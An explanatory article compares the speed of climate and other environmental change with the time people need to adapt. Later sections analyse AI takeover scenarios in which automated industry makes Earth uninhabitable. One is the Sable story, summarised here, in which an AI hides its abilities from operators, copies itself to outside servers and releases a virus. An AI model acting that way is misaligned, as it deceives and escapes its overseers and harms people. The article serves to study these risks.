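# Speed of environmental change and the time available for human adaptation

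## How fast the climate is changing, and what adaptation requires

The harm that environmental change does to people depends on its speed as well as its size. People respond to a warmer climate, a higher sea or dirtier air by moving, building, and changing their rules and habits, all of which take time. Most research concerns climate change, which unfolds over decades to centuries. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) describe a much faster case, in which automated factories build more automated factories and the resulting industry transforms land, atmosphere or oceans within years.

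The time people have to adapt depends on the rate of change, which is the amount by which a quantity shifts per year or per decade. For example, a coastal town might need fifteen years to agree on a sea wall, pay for it and build it. If the sea rises by a metre over a century, or a centimetre a year, it will have risen 15 centimetres by the time the wall is finished, 85 years before the full metre arrives. If the same metre arrives in five years, the town floods a decade before it has a wall.

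### The present pace

Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, estimate that human activity had warmed the planet to 1.37 °C above the 1850–1900 average in 2025. They put the current rate of warming at 0.27 °C per decade, with a likely range of 0.2 to 0.4, which equals the highest rate in the instrumental record. At that rate, another degree of warming would take about 37 years. Land, where people live, has warmed more than the ocean surface. Over the decade to 2025, land averaged 1.81 °C above the 1850–1900 level, and the ocean surface averaged 1.03 °C above it.

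Radiative forcing, a change in the Earth's energy balance measured in watts per square metre, drives the warming. Forster and colleagues put the human contribution at 3.10 watts per square metre in 2025, relative to 1750. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had estimated 2.72 for 2019. The latest annual increase slightly overstates the trend, because most of it came from a drop in wildfire smoke, which reflects sunlight.

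The rate of sea level rise is harder to pin down because it depends on the years chosen. Forster and colleagues find a rise of 3.84 millimetres a year over 2018–2025 and 3.67 over 2006–2025. The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) gives 4.75 millimetres a year for 2012–2025, up from 2.65 for 1993–2011. A single year can considerably change the average over a short period. The sea rose only 0.4 millimetres from 2024 to 2025, after a shift in Pacific conditions changed where rain fell, and this lowered the 2018–2025 average. At a constant rate of between 3.67 and 4.75 millimetres a year, the sea would take about 210 to 270 years to rise a metre.

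The rate of climate change roughly doubled between 1976–1995 and 2006–2025. Carbon dioxide is also rising faster. WMO data in CBS News' *Greenhouse gas levels set records in 2025, U.N. says, expressing alarm* put the concentration at 426.8 parts per million in 2025, up 2.8 in a year. The average yearly increase was 2.6 over the past decade, compared with 0.8 in the 1960s. Climate change has taken decades to speed up this much.

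### Adaptation, lead time and limits

The glossary in the IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Annex 1* defines adaptation as adjusting to the current or expected climate to limit harm or benefit from the change. The term can also apply to any other environmental change, such as toxic air or a poisoned river. Adaptation does not include prevention, so a law that forbids building on a flood plain counts as adaptation, but a law that cuts emissions does not, because it reduces the change itself.

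People adapt in three main ways. They can migrate, either seasonally or permanently. They can build or install sea walls, air conditioning, desalination plants and greenhouses. They can also change policy, for instance by rewriting building codes, rationing water or moving working hours to the night. These forms of adaptation depend on one another. Migrants need housing and a place that will admit them, and building a sea wall usually requires a government that will tax people for it.

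The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* distinguishes anticipatory from reactive adaptation, and incremental from transformational adaptation. The first distinction matters most when speed is the concern. A city that raises its dykes in response to a forecast starts years earlier than one that waits for a flood, though either city may adapt in time if the change is slow.

Adaptation lead time is the time from noticing a change to having working protection in place for the people affected. Someone has to detect the change, persuade others that it will continue, settle who pays, acquire land, and then build or move. Lead time is counted separately for each group of people affected, so a wall around the business district does not end it for the district next door.

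Adaptation to some changes is impossible. The IPCC's *Annex I* defines an adaptation limit as the point at which adaptive action can no longer secure someone's objectives, or a system's needs, from intolerable risk. At a hard limit no such action is possible, while at a soft limit options may exist but are not currently available to the people at risk. A household that cannot afford air conditioning has reached a soft limit, which a loan or a subsidy might remove. A low island under two metres of water is much closer to a hard limit, at least for people who want to stay there.

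Rapid change blurs the distinction between soft and hard limits to adaptation. If an option takes twenty years to deliver and the danger arrives in five, the limit is still classed as soft because the option exists, but it will come too late to protect the people at risk when the danger arrives.

### What people need from a place

A habitability threshold is the level of heat, food loss, toxicity or other change beyond which people cannot live in a place without artificial life support. People need breathable air, fresh water, food, and heat and humidity that their bodies can tolerate. They can survive for minutes without air, days without water and weeks without food. It is hard to set a single threshold for food or water because people store and ship both. A region that loses its harvest can stay inhabited as long as other regions still have grain and ship it there. Humid heat has the clearest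 physiological limit of these conditions.

The body produces heat even at rest and has to shed it. When the air is hotter than the skin, the body loses heat mainly through sweat, which cools only if it evaporates. According to *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* (Marino, 2026), people are safe while the evaporation they need is less than the maximum that the surrounding air, their clothing and the wind allow. Past that point, the body stores heat and its core temperature rises. The usual measure is wet-bulb temperature, the temperature to which evaporation can cool a parcel of air. It equals the ordinary air temperature at 100% humidity and is lower in drier air.

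In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber proposed that six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C would kill even a healthy person resting in the shade. They calculated that the planet would need to warm by 5 to 7 °C before such heat occurred somewhere every year. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* reviews later climate models that lowered this estimate to 3 to 4 °C for the Persian Gulf and South Asia. Weather stations in both regions have already recorded short episodes with wet-bulb temperatures near or slightly above 35 °C, as *Who Pays the Heat Debt?* notes.

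The 35 °C wet-bulb limit came from physics, and laboratories have since tested it on people. Researchers at Penn State University put young, healthy volunteers in a chamber and raised the heat or humidity in steps until their core temperature began to climb. In warm, humid air, that happened at a wet-bulb temperature of about 30.6 °C, according to *Why not 35 C*. In *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) tested whether a turning point in a short experiment marks a real limit. They found the turning point for each of 12 volunteers, which averaged about 32.3 °C, then exposed the same people to conditions above and below it for up to nine hours. At 33.7 °C, core temperature rose continuously, at a rate that would have led to heat stroke within ten hours. At 30.9 °C, it rose so slowly that heat stroke would have taken more than a day.

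Below the turning point, the volunteers were still at risk, but they had more time and a cool night might have rescued them, so the heat limit depends partly on how long the exposure lasts.

In *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*, Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues (2023) modelled the conditions that cause death rather than those in which core temperature first starts to rise. They calculated what would raise core temperature to 43 °C, which is almost always fatal, over six hours in the shade. In very humid air, their limit is close to the older wet-bulb limit of 35 °C. In dry heat it is far lower, because the body cannot sweat fast enough, and it is lowest for people over 65.

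| Relative humidity | Younger adults: wet-bulb limit (air temperature) | Older adults: wet-bulb limit (air temperature) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.8 °C (53.2 °C) | 21.9 °C (46.4 °C) |
| 25% | 31.3 °C (49.9 °C) | 27.8 °C (45.4 °C) |
| 50% | 33.6 °C (43.3 °C) | 32.6 °C (42.1 °C) |
| 90% | 34.1 °C (35.6 °C) | 33.7 °C (35.2 °C) |

Three of the four heat-exchange models compared in *HomoTherm* give a survivable limit above 37 °C, higher than the original calculation. That calculation holds the skin at 35 °C, but real skin warms as blood flows to it, and warmer skin sheds more heat. The correction is reasonable, but volunteers were heading for heat stroke at 33.7 °C, and that is stronger evidence than a model that predicts they would have been fine. For healthy young adults in humid air, trouble starts at about 31 to 32 °C, and death within hours comes a few degrees higher. For older people, both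 happen at lower temperatures.

### How much time is left

Adaptation succeeds if its lead time, *L*, is shorter than *T*, the time between when people notice a change and when it crosses a habitability threshold. At a hard limit, adaptation fails however short *L* is.

If the change is steady, *T* is the remaining margin divided by the rate:

*T* = margin ÷ rate

Forster and colleagues calculate when human-induced warming will reach 1.5 °C, the mark in the Paris climate agreement. The remaining margin is 0.13 °C (1.5 minus 1.37). At 0.27 °C per decade, that lasts about five years, so warming reaches 1.5 °C around 2030. People will go on living beyond this policy target, but the same calculation applies to thresholds that matter more. At the same rate, warming reaches 2 °C in the late 2040s. The environmental news outlet Grist reports that a study by Radley Horton of Columbia University and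 colleagues found that 2 °C could make more than a third of the Earth's land too hot for people over 60.

The laboratory revision lowered the humid-heat limit from 35 °C to 32.3 °C, which removes 2.7 °C of margin. By the formula, this would shorten the time available to adapt by a century if the worst humid heat in a given place rose as fast as the global average does now, which is a simplification. The loss would be five years if a century's warming came in five years.

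Many quantities do not grow steadily. Something that builds more of itself grows exponentially: it doubles, and then takes the same time to double again. Call the doubling time *D*, and let *f* be the fraction of the threshold that the change has already reached. After *t* years the fraction is *f* × 2^(*t*/*D*). Setting that equal to 1 and solving for *t* gives the time left:

*T* = *D* × log₂(1/*f*)

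Suppose a change has reached 1% of the threshold. It must double about 6.6 times to reach the threshold (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6). If it grows by about 3% a year, it doubles every 23 years and reaches the threshold in roughly 150 years. If it doubles every year, it reaches the threshold in less than seven years.

| Fraction of threshold reached | Doublings left | Years left if *D* = 23 years | Years left if *D* = 1 year |
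|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 153 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 76 | 3.3 |
| 25% | 2 | 46 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 23 | 1 |

If a society ignores the change until it is a tenth of the way to the threshold, half of the doublings have already happened. The society then has 76 years left at the slow doubling time, which is enough for most government construction projects, but only a little over three years at the fast one.

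Extending today's rate in a straight line also overestimates how long an exponential change will take to reach a threshold. A change that is at 1% of the threshold and doubles every year is currently advancing by about 0.7% of the threshold per year. At that rate, the remaining 99% would take 143 years, but with continued doubling it takes 6.6 years.

If the threshold is twice as high as estimated, exponential change takes only one doubling time longer to reach it, whereas steady change starting from zero takes twice as long. Under exponential change, a measure that lets people tolerate twice as much change also adds only one doubling time, which is 23 years in the slow case and one year in the fast case. To gain that much time again, they need another measure that adds as much tolerance as they already have.

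The formula assumes that the growth continues and that the damage keeps pace with it. Either assumption could fail, because a shortage of materials or customers can stop growth, and oceans and ice sheets respond slowly.

Writers on the subject hold one of five views: people survive climate change because it is slow; automated industry would change the environment faster than people could adapt; physical change will stay slow even with advanced AI; AI would speed up adaptation as much as damage; or control over the change matters more than its speed. Those who hold the first four views disagree about the size of *T* or *L*, while those who hold the fifth doubt that comparing *T* and *L* is enough to determine whether people can adapt.

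## The view that people survive climate change because it is slow

Most people who have estimated the chance that climate change will kill everyone think it is very small. This is partly because warming takes decades, so people can move, rebuild and grow richer while it happens. They also rely on facts that have little to do with time, such as that people live in climates ranging from tropical to Arctic. If the environment changed much faster, the reasons that depend on time would weaken, but the others might not.

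### The estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change over the following century at 1 in 1,000, the highest of the well-known estimates. Existential catastrophes include human extinction and any collapse from which humanity never recovers.

In *Climate Change & Longtermism*, Halstead (2023) built several models of the risk that climate change causes human extinction directly, through effects such as heat and failed harvests, and struggled to get an estimate above 1 in 100,000 over all time. Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk, mainly through war between major powers, is also about 1 in 100,000, and the estimate rarely exceeds 1 in 1,000 even with pessimistic inputs.

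80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, is even more confident about direct effects. Its *Climate change* puts the direct risk of extinction below 1 in 1,000,000 and the indirect risk at around 1 in 10,000. An earlier version put them at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 respectively. The indirect figure rests on a guess that the indirect risk is at most a few orders of magnitude higher than the direct risk. This is a weak basis because climate change might help start a nuclear war even if it could never kill everyone directly.

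Probabilities this small also require great confidence in the models behind them. If, for illustration, there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that climate models fail badly at extreme temperatures, and a 1 in 100 chance that such a failure would kill everyone, that alone would make the risk 1 in 100,000, ten times 80,000 Hours' highest estimate. 80,000 Hours argues that unknown effects could push temperatures either way and should mostly cancel out. That is a good reason to trust the central forecast, but extinction would come from the extremes. It seems reasonable to accept that extinction is very unlikely without trusting the exact probability.

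Ord has since lowered his assessment of the risk without giving a new number. *The Precipice Revisited* says emissions are heading for the lower half of the range that scientists considered, well short of the worst case. The IPCC has also narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C. Both changes make extreme warming less likely. One reply to *The Precipice Revisited* points out, however, that the IPCC now expects serious harm at lower temperatures than it did in 2014, by about a degree for some kinds of harm. There may therefore be less warming than Ord feared, but more harm from each degree.

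### Why some people would survive

Defenders of this view first argue that there is a limit to how hot the planet could get. Halstead expects about 2.7 °C of warming by 2100 under current policies, with a 5% chance of 4 °C and a well below 1% chance of 6 °C. Burning all the fossil fuel that people could ever extract, up to about three trillion tonnes of carbon, would most likely cause 7 °C of warming, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5 °C. It would raise carbon dioxide to around 2,000 parts per million, but models suggest that a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans evaporate, needs at least 3,000.

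The worst case comes from a simple and disputed climate model in which the clouds that shade much of the ocean break up when carbon dioxide reaches around 1,200 to 1,300 parts per million, about three times the present concentration. Their loss would add 8 °C of warming, for a total of roughly 13 °C. According to 80,000 Hours, people could then not work outdoors for most of the year in the tropics, or for about half the year in regions that are now temperate. One expert it consulted expected hundreds of millions of deaths from drought and failed harvests. Yet much of the Earth's land would stay habitable even if nobody adapted.

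If all the polar ice melted, the sea would rise by about 80 metres and flood fifty major cities, but most land would stay dry. Food is a harder problem, because more than 10 °C of warming would probably end farming in India, though not in many cooler countries.

As further evidence, Halstead notes that *Homo sapiens* has lived through global temperatures 5 °C below and 1 °C above the pre-industrial level, and that earlier hominids survived when the world was 2.5 to 4 °C warmer. These ancestors were far fewer and had far less technology. Halstead acknowledges, however, that they hunted and gathered, while eight billion people now depend on farms.

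### Which buffers need time

Only some of the things that protect people from climate change would still work if the change were sudden. The table compares a change spread over a century with the same change in five years. The growth rate and building lifetime are illustrative. The migration figure is roughly 2.5% of the world's population, the share that a two-metre rise in sea level would displace without new defences.

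| Buffer | Change over a century | Same change in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Range of inhabited climates | Some regions stay habitable | Same regions stay habitable |
| Income growth of 2% a year | Incomes rise about sevenfold | Incomes rise about 10% |
| Buildings that last 50 years | Owners rebuild everything twice | Owners rebuild a tenth |
| Migration of 200 million people | 2 million move each year | 40 million move each year |
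| Farming | Farmers can change crops and move fields many times | Farmers get about five harvests to adjust |
| Cuts to emissions | Governments can change course | Most of the change comes before new policies take effect |

Defenders of this view stress wealth most as a buffer. The scenarios with the highest emissions usually assume the fastest economic growth, since a richer world uses more energy. In the IPCC's highest-emission scenario, average income passes $100,000 a year in every region by 2100. Halstead concludes that climate change will probably be largest where people are best able to cope with it. But Halstead also notes an important exception, that 29 countries with populations in the millions remain close to subsistence after 70 years of little growth. Many of the places that face the worst heat may have little of this buffer even if warming is slow.

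Sea defences show how much adaptation can achieve when there is time. According to 80,000 Hours, dikes and other measures could reduce the number of people displaced by a two-metre rise in sea level from about 200 million to less than half a million. Tokyo sank by about four metres relative to the sea during the twentieth century, but people did not abandon the city. It sank at around 40 millimetres a year, roughly ten times the present rate of sea level rise. Still, Tokyo is one city in a rich country, and even there the change took decades.

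The speed of warming also matters in a dispute over famine. *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming*, a forum discussion, covers a 2023 estimate by Richards and colleagues that 8 to 12 °C of warming by 2100 would starve about six billion people. A critic in the discussion objects that the estimate holds the area and use of farmland constant. The objection is fair for warming over 80 years, because farmers would plough new land in Canada and Siberia as the old fields failed. If the warming took five years, they would have little time to clear land, build roads and find seed that suits the soil, so constant farmland would be a much more realistic assumption.

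Even the protection humanity gets from living in a wide range of climates depends partly on having time. It protects people who already live in the cooler regions, but everyone else has to move there, and the residents may not let them in. The cooler regions also import food, fuel and medicine from places that might be collapsing.

### The condition for extinction

Some defenders say that humans would go extinct only if the climate changed faster than any population could adapt. The lead time *L* would have to be longer than the available time *T* in every inhabited place, or every place would have to reach a hard limit. The species survives if people in even one region adapt in time or don't need to adapt.

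Extinction is a very demanding condition, which explains why the estimates are so low. Enormous losses could occur without meeting it. If 95% of humanity died and the rest lived on in Patagonia, Scandinavia and New Zealand, the defenders of this view would still be right that humans would not go extinct.

The slowness of climate change matters less to the argument that humanity would avoid extinction than to the argument that most people would survive. At up to 13 °C of warming, some land stays habitable whether the heat takes ten years or two hundred. The claim that most people would survive relies much more on new buildings, new farmland and gradual migration, which take time, so it would be much weaker if the change were sudden. 80,000 Hours thinks it extremely unlikely that climate change would kill more than a billion people, even in the worst 1% of scenarios, and expects any such loss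 to be gradual, perhaps over a century.

### Cascades, tipping points and the geological past

"Climate Endgame" (Kemp et al., 2022) called for research into the worst outcomes of climate change, including mass death, fragile societies and combinations of disasters. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, argues that writers like Ord replaced the question of whether humanity would survive with the easier one of whether warming would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. They found that it would not and concluded that humanity would survive. But people could die out on a habitable planet if warming combined with war, disease and hunger.

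Kemp illustrates this with an imagined scenario. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4 °C. After a hurricane strikes New York, NATO starts spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. The spraying worsens international tensions, a nuclear war breaks out, and the resulting nuclear winter also ends the spraying. The survivors then face 4.5 °C of warming within decades, along with new pandemics and an escaped strain of smallpox, and they cannot rebuild the industry they need.

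This sequence of events is speculative, as Kemp says, and every step would have to happen. But stopping the spraying is a real way that slow warming could become fast. The reflective particles offset warming from greenhouse gases, so if the spraying stopped, several decades of warming could occur within years. The total warming would be no greater than without the spraying, so the cooler regions would still be habitable. People elsewhere would have less time to adapt than they had expected, possibly just after a war had destroyed their ability to do so.

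Tipping points could also speed up the change. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself. Kemp cites an assessment that six of 16 such systems are highly likely to tip at 1.5 to 2 °C of warming, including the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica, though ice sheets collapse slowly. Halstead estimates that losing the West Antarctic sheet would raise the sea by about five metres over a century, slightly faster than Tokyo sank. The cloud model is a bigger problem for the argument from slowness, because the extra 8 °C might arrive within years or decades. Over ten years, that would be about 30 times the present rate of warming. Halstead replies that carbon dioxide is now unlikely to reach the level required, but this does not show that people could adapt if the clouds did break up.

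Kemp also says that rapid warming this century could be ten times as fast as the warming during the end-Permian extinction, the worst on record. One study suggests that about 5.2 °C of warming would probably cause another mass extinction. Halstead replies that the volcanoes responsible for earlier extinctions also released toxic metals and other poisons, and that Pangea, the single supercontinent of the time, removed carbon dioxide from the air inefficiently. After Pangea broke up, hot periods did not cause mass extinctions. About 56 million years ago, the planet warmed by 5 °C to roughly 17 °C above the pre-industrial level, yet the only known extinctions were among single-celled organisms on the seabed.

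That episode shows that life can flourish on a much hotter planet, but it provides little evidence about whether life can cope with faster warming. The 5 °C of warming took between 3,000 and 20,000 years, so the present warming is roughly 16 to 110 times as fast as the average rate then. At the end of the last ice age, some regions warmed by several degrees within a century and few plant species died out, but those regions started from a colder climate. Halstead accepts that nothing in the record matches a global rise of 4 °C in a century from today's starting point.

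The two sides also disagree about how likely extreme warming is. Kemp cites a 2015 estimate by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman of about a 10% chance of more than 6 °C, and concedes that newer science would lower it slightly. *Good news on climate change* argues for a larger reduction, because emissions forecasts have fallen as well. Its two authors disagree about the absolute risk but agree that it has fallen, and by roughly how much. The defenders have the better evidence on this point, at least while governments keep their current policies.

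The argument about cascades is harder to settle. Halstead replies that the most dangerous rivalries, between the United States and China or Russia, have causes that climate change barely affects, though it could matter more to the rivalry between India and Pakistan. Halstead also admits that there is almost no literature on many inputs to the war model. Kemp does not claim extinction is likely. He thinks a single hazard probably would not cause it and that nobody knows whether a combination could. The disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give chains of events that nobody can yet estimate well.

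### What follows for faster change

Defenders of this view apply it only to slow change. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) bases its optimism on "decades or centuries of warming" and recommends "Climate Endgame" to readers who want the opposing case. The defenders' low estimates are for slow warming, so they are not evidence that people could adapt to a similar change in five years.

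For the same total climate change, speed alone mostly affects how many people survive, rather than whether humans go extinct. If 7 °C of warming came in a decade, hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die, because they would have little time to move, or to build and farm elsewhere, but people in the coolest regions would still have a tolerable climate.

Faster change might also be larger. Defenders of this view base their upper limit on warming on the amount of fossil fuel in the ground, which holds about three trillion tonnes of carbon even if an economy burns it all in ten years. That limit would not apply to industry that altered the planet in other ways, such as by releasing enormous amounts of heat or a toxic gas. If the gas spread through the whole atmosphere, people could not escape it by moving to another region, as they might escape warming by moving somewhere cooler.

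Living in a wide range of climates would also help people less if change kept doubling quickly. If people in the safest region can tolerate four times as much change as people in the most exposed one, they have 46 more years to prepare when change doubles every 23 years, but only two more when it doubles every year.

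## The view that automated industry would outrun human adaptation

In the scenarios behind this view, automated industry keeps growing until the Earth no longer supports people, mostly without anyone intending to kill them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a single AI that overheats the planet or blocks its sunlight. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes competing companies that use up land, water and air. Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman describe machines taking over farmland. Some of these scenarios depend heavily on speed, while others would end much the same way even if they took a century.

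### One AI that overheats or darkens the Earth

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. MIRI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at everything. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone, though not out of malice. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they compare people's position to that of orangutans, whose forests people destroy for the land even though most people wish them well.

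The book illustrates this with a story about an AI called Sable, which I'd Rather Be Writing's *book review if anyone builds it everyone dies* summarises. Sable hides its abilities from its operators and copies itself to outside servers. It then releases a virus that causes cancer, which leads people to depend on AI-designed gene therapies and devote more computing power to AI. Later it develops tiny molecular machines and fusion reactors. The reactors multiply until the Earth is too hot for people, though not for factories, and the oceans boil away.

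In this scenario, the people who survived the cancer would die of heat long before the oceans boiled. But some land would probably stay habitable after 13 °C of warming, so the power plants would have to heat the planet by more than that to kill everyone who lacked artificial cooling.

In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why an AI might do this. The AI would start out on Earth, where it could use the oceans to cool its computers. It could build in space instead, but sparing the Earth would slow it down, and distant galaxies are steadily moving out of reach. The AI would therefore have a reason to hurry, and its speed is part of the danger to people.

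An AI that moved its industry into space could still kill everyone by taking the sunlight. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to surround the Sun with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere or Dyson swarm). Only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, but plants and a stable climate depend on it. The AI could leave a gap in the collectors that followed the Earth around its orbit. It would also have to aim the collectors' infrared radiation away from the Earth to avoid overheating it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky estimates that all this would take about the same share of the Sun's output as $77 is of $170 billion. Whether an AI would give up even that much depends on its goals rather than its speed.

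The speed of change matters more if the planet heats up than if it loses sunlight. If power plants heated the planet over a century, people could move towards the poles and build cooled shelters, provided the AI let them. Without sunlight, plants would die everywhere, and billions of people would have to live on food grown under lamps. A century's notice would help, but feeding them this way would still be an enormous project.

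The provision about the AI letting them is important. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI gives three reasons why a superintelligence might wipe people out:

- It could take the air, water, sunlight and other resources that they need.
- It could kill them as potential rivals, since they might build a second superintelligence.
- It could build so much infrastructure that waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable.

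The third route depends most on speed, and MIRI thinks it could take only "a few months". The speed of environmental change hardly matters if the AI kills people as rivals.

Another motive Soares gives in *But why would the AI kill us?* is that an AI could burn living things for fuel. By a figure he recalls from memory, burning everything alive on a square metre of land yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. That gain would be valuable to industry that doubles in days but trivial to industry that doubles every few years.

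In a reply to Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano finds it more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate, and thinks this matters much more than the Dyson sphere. He disagrees with Soares about whether an AI would let people die, because keeping the Earth livable might delay the AI by only about a month. But he agrees that industry growing as fast as possible would ruin the human habitat. His agreement makes the physical part of the argument more credible, because he rejects much of the rest.

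Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II* that the Sable story "isn't a prediction" and that the future could go many other ways. They make a firmer claim in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, that a superintelligence would most likely consume the Earth for resources and wipe out humanity in the process. This claim is easier to defend than the story, but it leaves open how long the process would take.

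### Many companies that use up what people need

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes scenarios that begin with software that manages staff better than managers do. Companies that refuse to use it fall behind, so nearly all companies automate. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other in materials, property, construction and utilities, and their robots can build almost anything. Eventually this "production web" needs nothing from companies outside it, even though no single AI has taken over.

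For a long time people are delighted by the abundance of cheap goods. Regulators can't follow the companies' transactions and struggle to show any harm to customers. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the facilities are too well defended to shut down, and people rely on them for basic needs. The companies then gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

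People would die from the loss of food, water or oxygen, and food and water would almost certainly run out before oxygen. Burning all the fossil fuel that people could extract would use only about 1% of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Industry would have to do something far larger than burn fuel to remove enough oxygen to make the air unbreathable.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. Each version ends the same way because competition rewards whoever produces fastest, whichever jobs are lost first. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and the straggler catches up.

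In the fast version of Critch's story, software-run organisations learn to negotiate deals with companies. They reach almost every major company within 150 days and start building well-defended facilities within six months. In the second year, three of the organisations begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day until it runs out of resources. If none shut down, their number would double about every nine hours, and a harm that had reached 1% of a habitability threshold would cross it in two and a half days. The expansion in the story goes on for months, so something must slow it down, probably a shortage of materials.

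Critch asks readers not to focus on speed and takes no position on how quickly any of this could happen. That makes sense because people in the stories lose control of the companies before they lose the farmland and water. In the slow versions, people might have decades to build desalination plants or indoor farms. But they notice the danger late because life is going well, and by then they depend on the companies they would have to resist. Even a slow change could therefore leave them very little time to adapt.

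The fast version includes construction that could help people adapt. By the end of the first year, robots are building 100,000 free houses a day, and automated farms are on course to feed much of humanity. At four people per house, that rate would rehouse everyone displaced by a two-metre rise in sea level in less than a year and a half. People in the story die because the industry that could quickly build protection stops serving them.

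Competition alone doesn't explain why that happens. A company that served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient as one that didn't, and its shareholders would want food and breathable air. Critch partly answers this by supposing that training has given the companies opaque objectives, which rewarded productive business practices without including human survival. Competition then makes the problem harder to fix, because a country that tightens its rules falls behind those that don't.

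### Machines that outbid people for farmland

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, into five categories. Four involve an intent to kill, by states, institutions, individuals or AI itself. The remaining category is unintentional omnicide, which the paper illustrates with a story about industrial progress.

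Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and many people come to see them as friends. Some places give robots legal rights, and voters start choosing politicians who promise to follow an AI's advice. From 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon do almost every job better than people. They become the main producers and consumers, and the majority of voters. Almost everyone loses their income and political power, except a few people who own robots.

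The environment becomes deadly only at this stage. In more and more regions, solar panels and other infrastructure for machines earn more than farming. Food runs short, and pollution that is harmless to machines rises in some places. People protest, but they have neither the votes nor the money to change anything, and machines kill those who turn violent. Most of the remaining people die within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture, mainly from hunger but also from pollution.

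To see why lost income matters so much, suppose a hectare earns its owner $3,000 a year under solar panels and $1,000 under wheat, so the owner installs the panels. In an ordinary food shortage, hungry people would pay more for wheat until growing it earned more than solar. But people without incomes can't raise the price, however hungry they are. They face a soft limit to adaptation, since farmers could still grow the food.

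More time would help only if people used it to regain income or power. If they didn't, converting the farms more slowly would mainly delay the deaths. If the conversion took a century, the population might shrink less through famine than through poor families having fewer children. Critch and Tsimerman's story depends on speed partly because they deliberately leave extinction through falling birth rates out of their taxonomy and concentrate on more abrupt events, in which most people are killed.

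The robot workers in the story pledge to donate their earnings to charity, yet people starve at the end, and it is never explained why the donations don't buy them food. Perhaps the robots favour other causes or break their pledges. Either would require a further assumption about what the robots want, so lost purchasing power alone doesn't quite account for the starvation.

### The argument in premises

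These scenarios suggest a general argument, though none of the writers sets it out in this form:

1. Automated industry will build more of itself, with a doubling time of about a year or less.
2. Whoever or whatever directs it will not hold it back to protect people.
3. Within years, it will push heat, darkness, food loss or toxicity past a habitability threshold almost everywhere.
4. People will need longer than that to get working protection in place.

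If all four are true, most people die. The writers give much better support for some of the premises than for others.

| Premise | Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI | Critch | Critch and Tsimerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast self-expansion | Partly argued | Assumed in the fast version, unnecessary in the slow ones | Assumed |
| Indifference to human needs | Argued at length | Argued from competition, with bad objectives assumed | Assumed as part of the story |
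| Thresholds crossed within years | Mostly assumed | Assumed in the fast version, unnecessary in the slow ones | Assumed |
| Longer lead times | Mostly assumed | Not argued | Not argued |

MIRI's main argument for fast self-expansion is speed of thought. It asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, and so do about two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, but argues that they could plan carefully, run simulations and work with tiny machines or microbes, which build and test things much faster than human-sized equipment does.

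This is better evidence for fast invention than for fast construction. Even with an excellent power plant design, someone still has to mine the ore and move the concrete, unless the tiny machines work as hoped. *The industrial explosion* addresses construction more directly, describing three stages of growth in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. This would require fast physical production as well as very capable AI, and the growth rates need separate evidence.

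Yudkowsky and Soares put far more effort into arguing that AI would be indifferent to humans. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target. For instance, an AI might want to preserve humanity but alter people to suit its other preferences, much as people who love nature might still remove its worst parasites. Reviewers have concentrated on similar issues. Lawfare's review lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman AI. None concerns how quickly industry could make the Earth uninhabitable.

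The second premise could hold without indifference, because rivalry could have the same effect. Christiano points out that going a few days faster gains little for a society as a whole but could win one side of a conflict a much larger share of the resources. An AI, a company or a government that cared about people might keep building despite the damage because it feared that a rival would not stop. Rivalry seems a stronger basis for the premise than a claim about what every superintelligence would want, and it fits Critch's account of competition.

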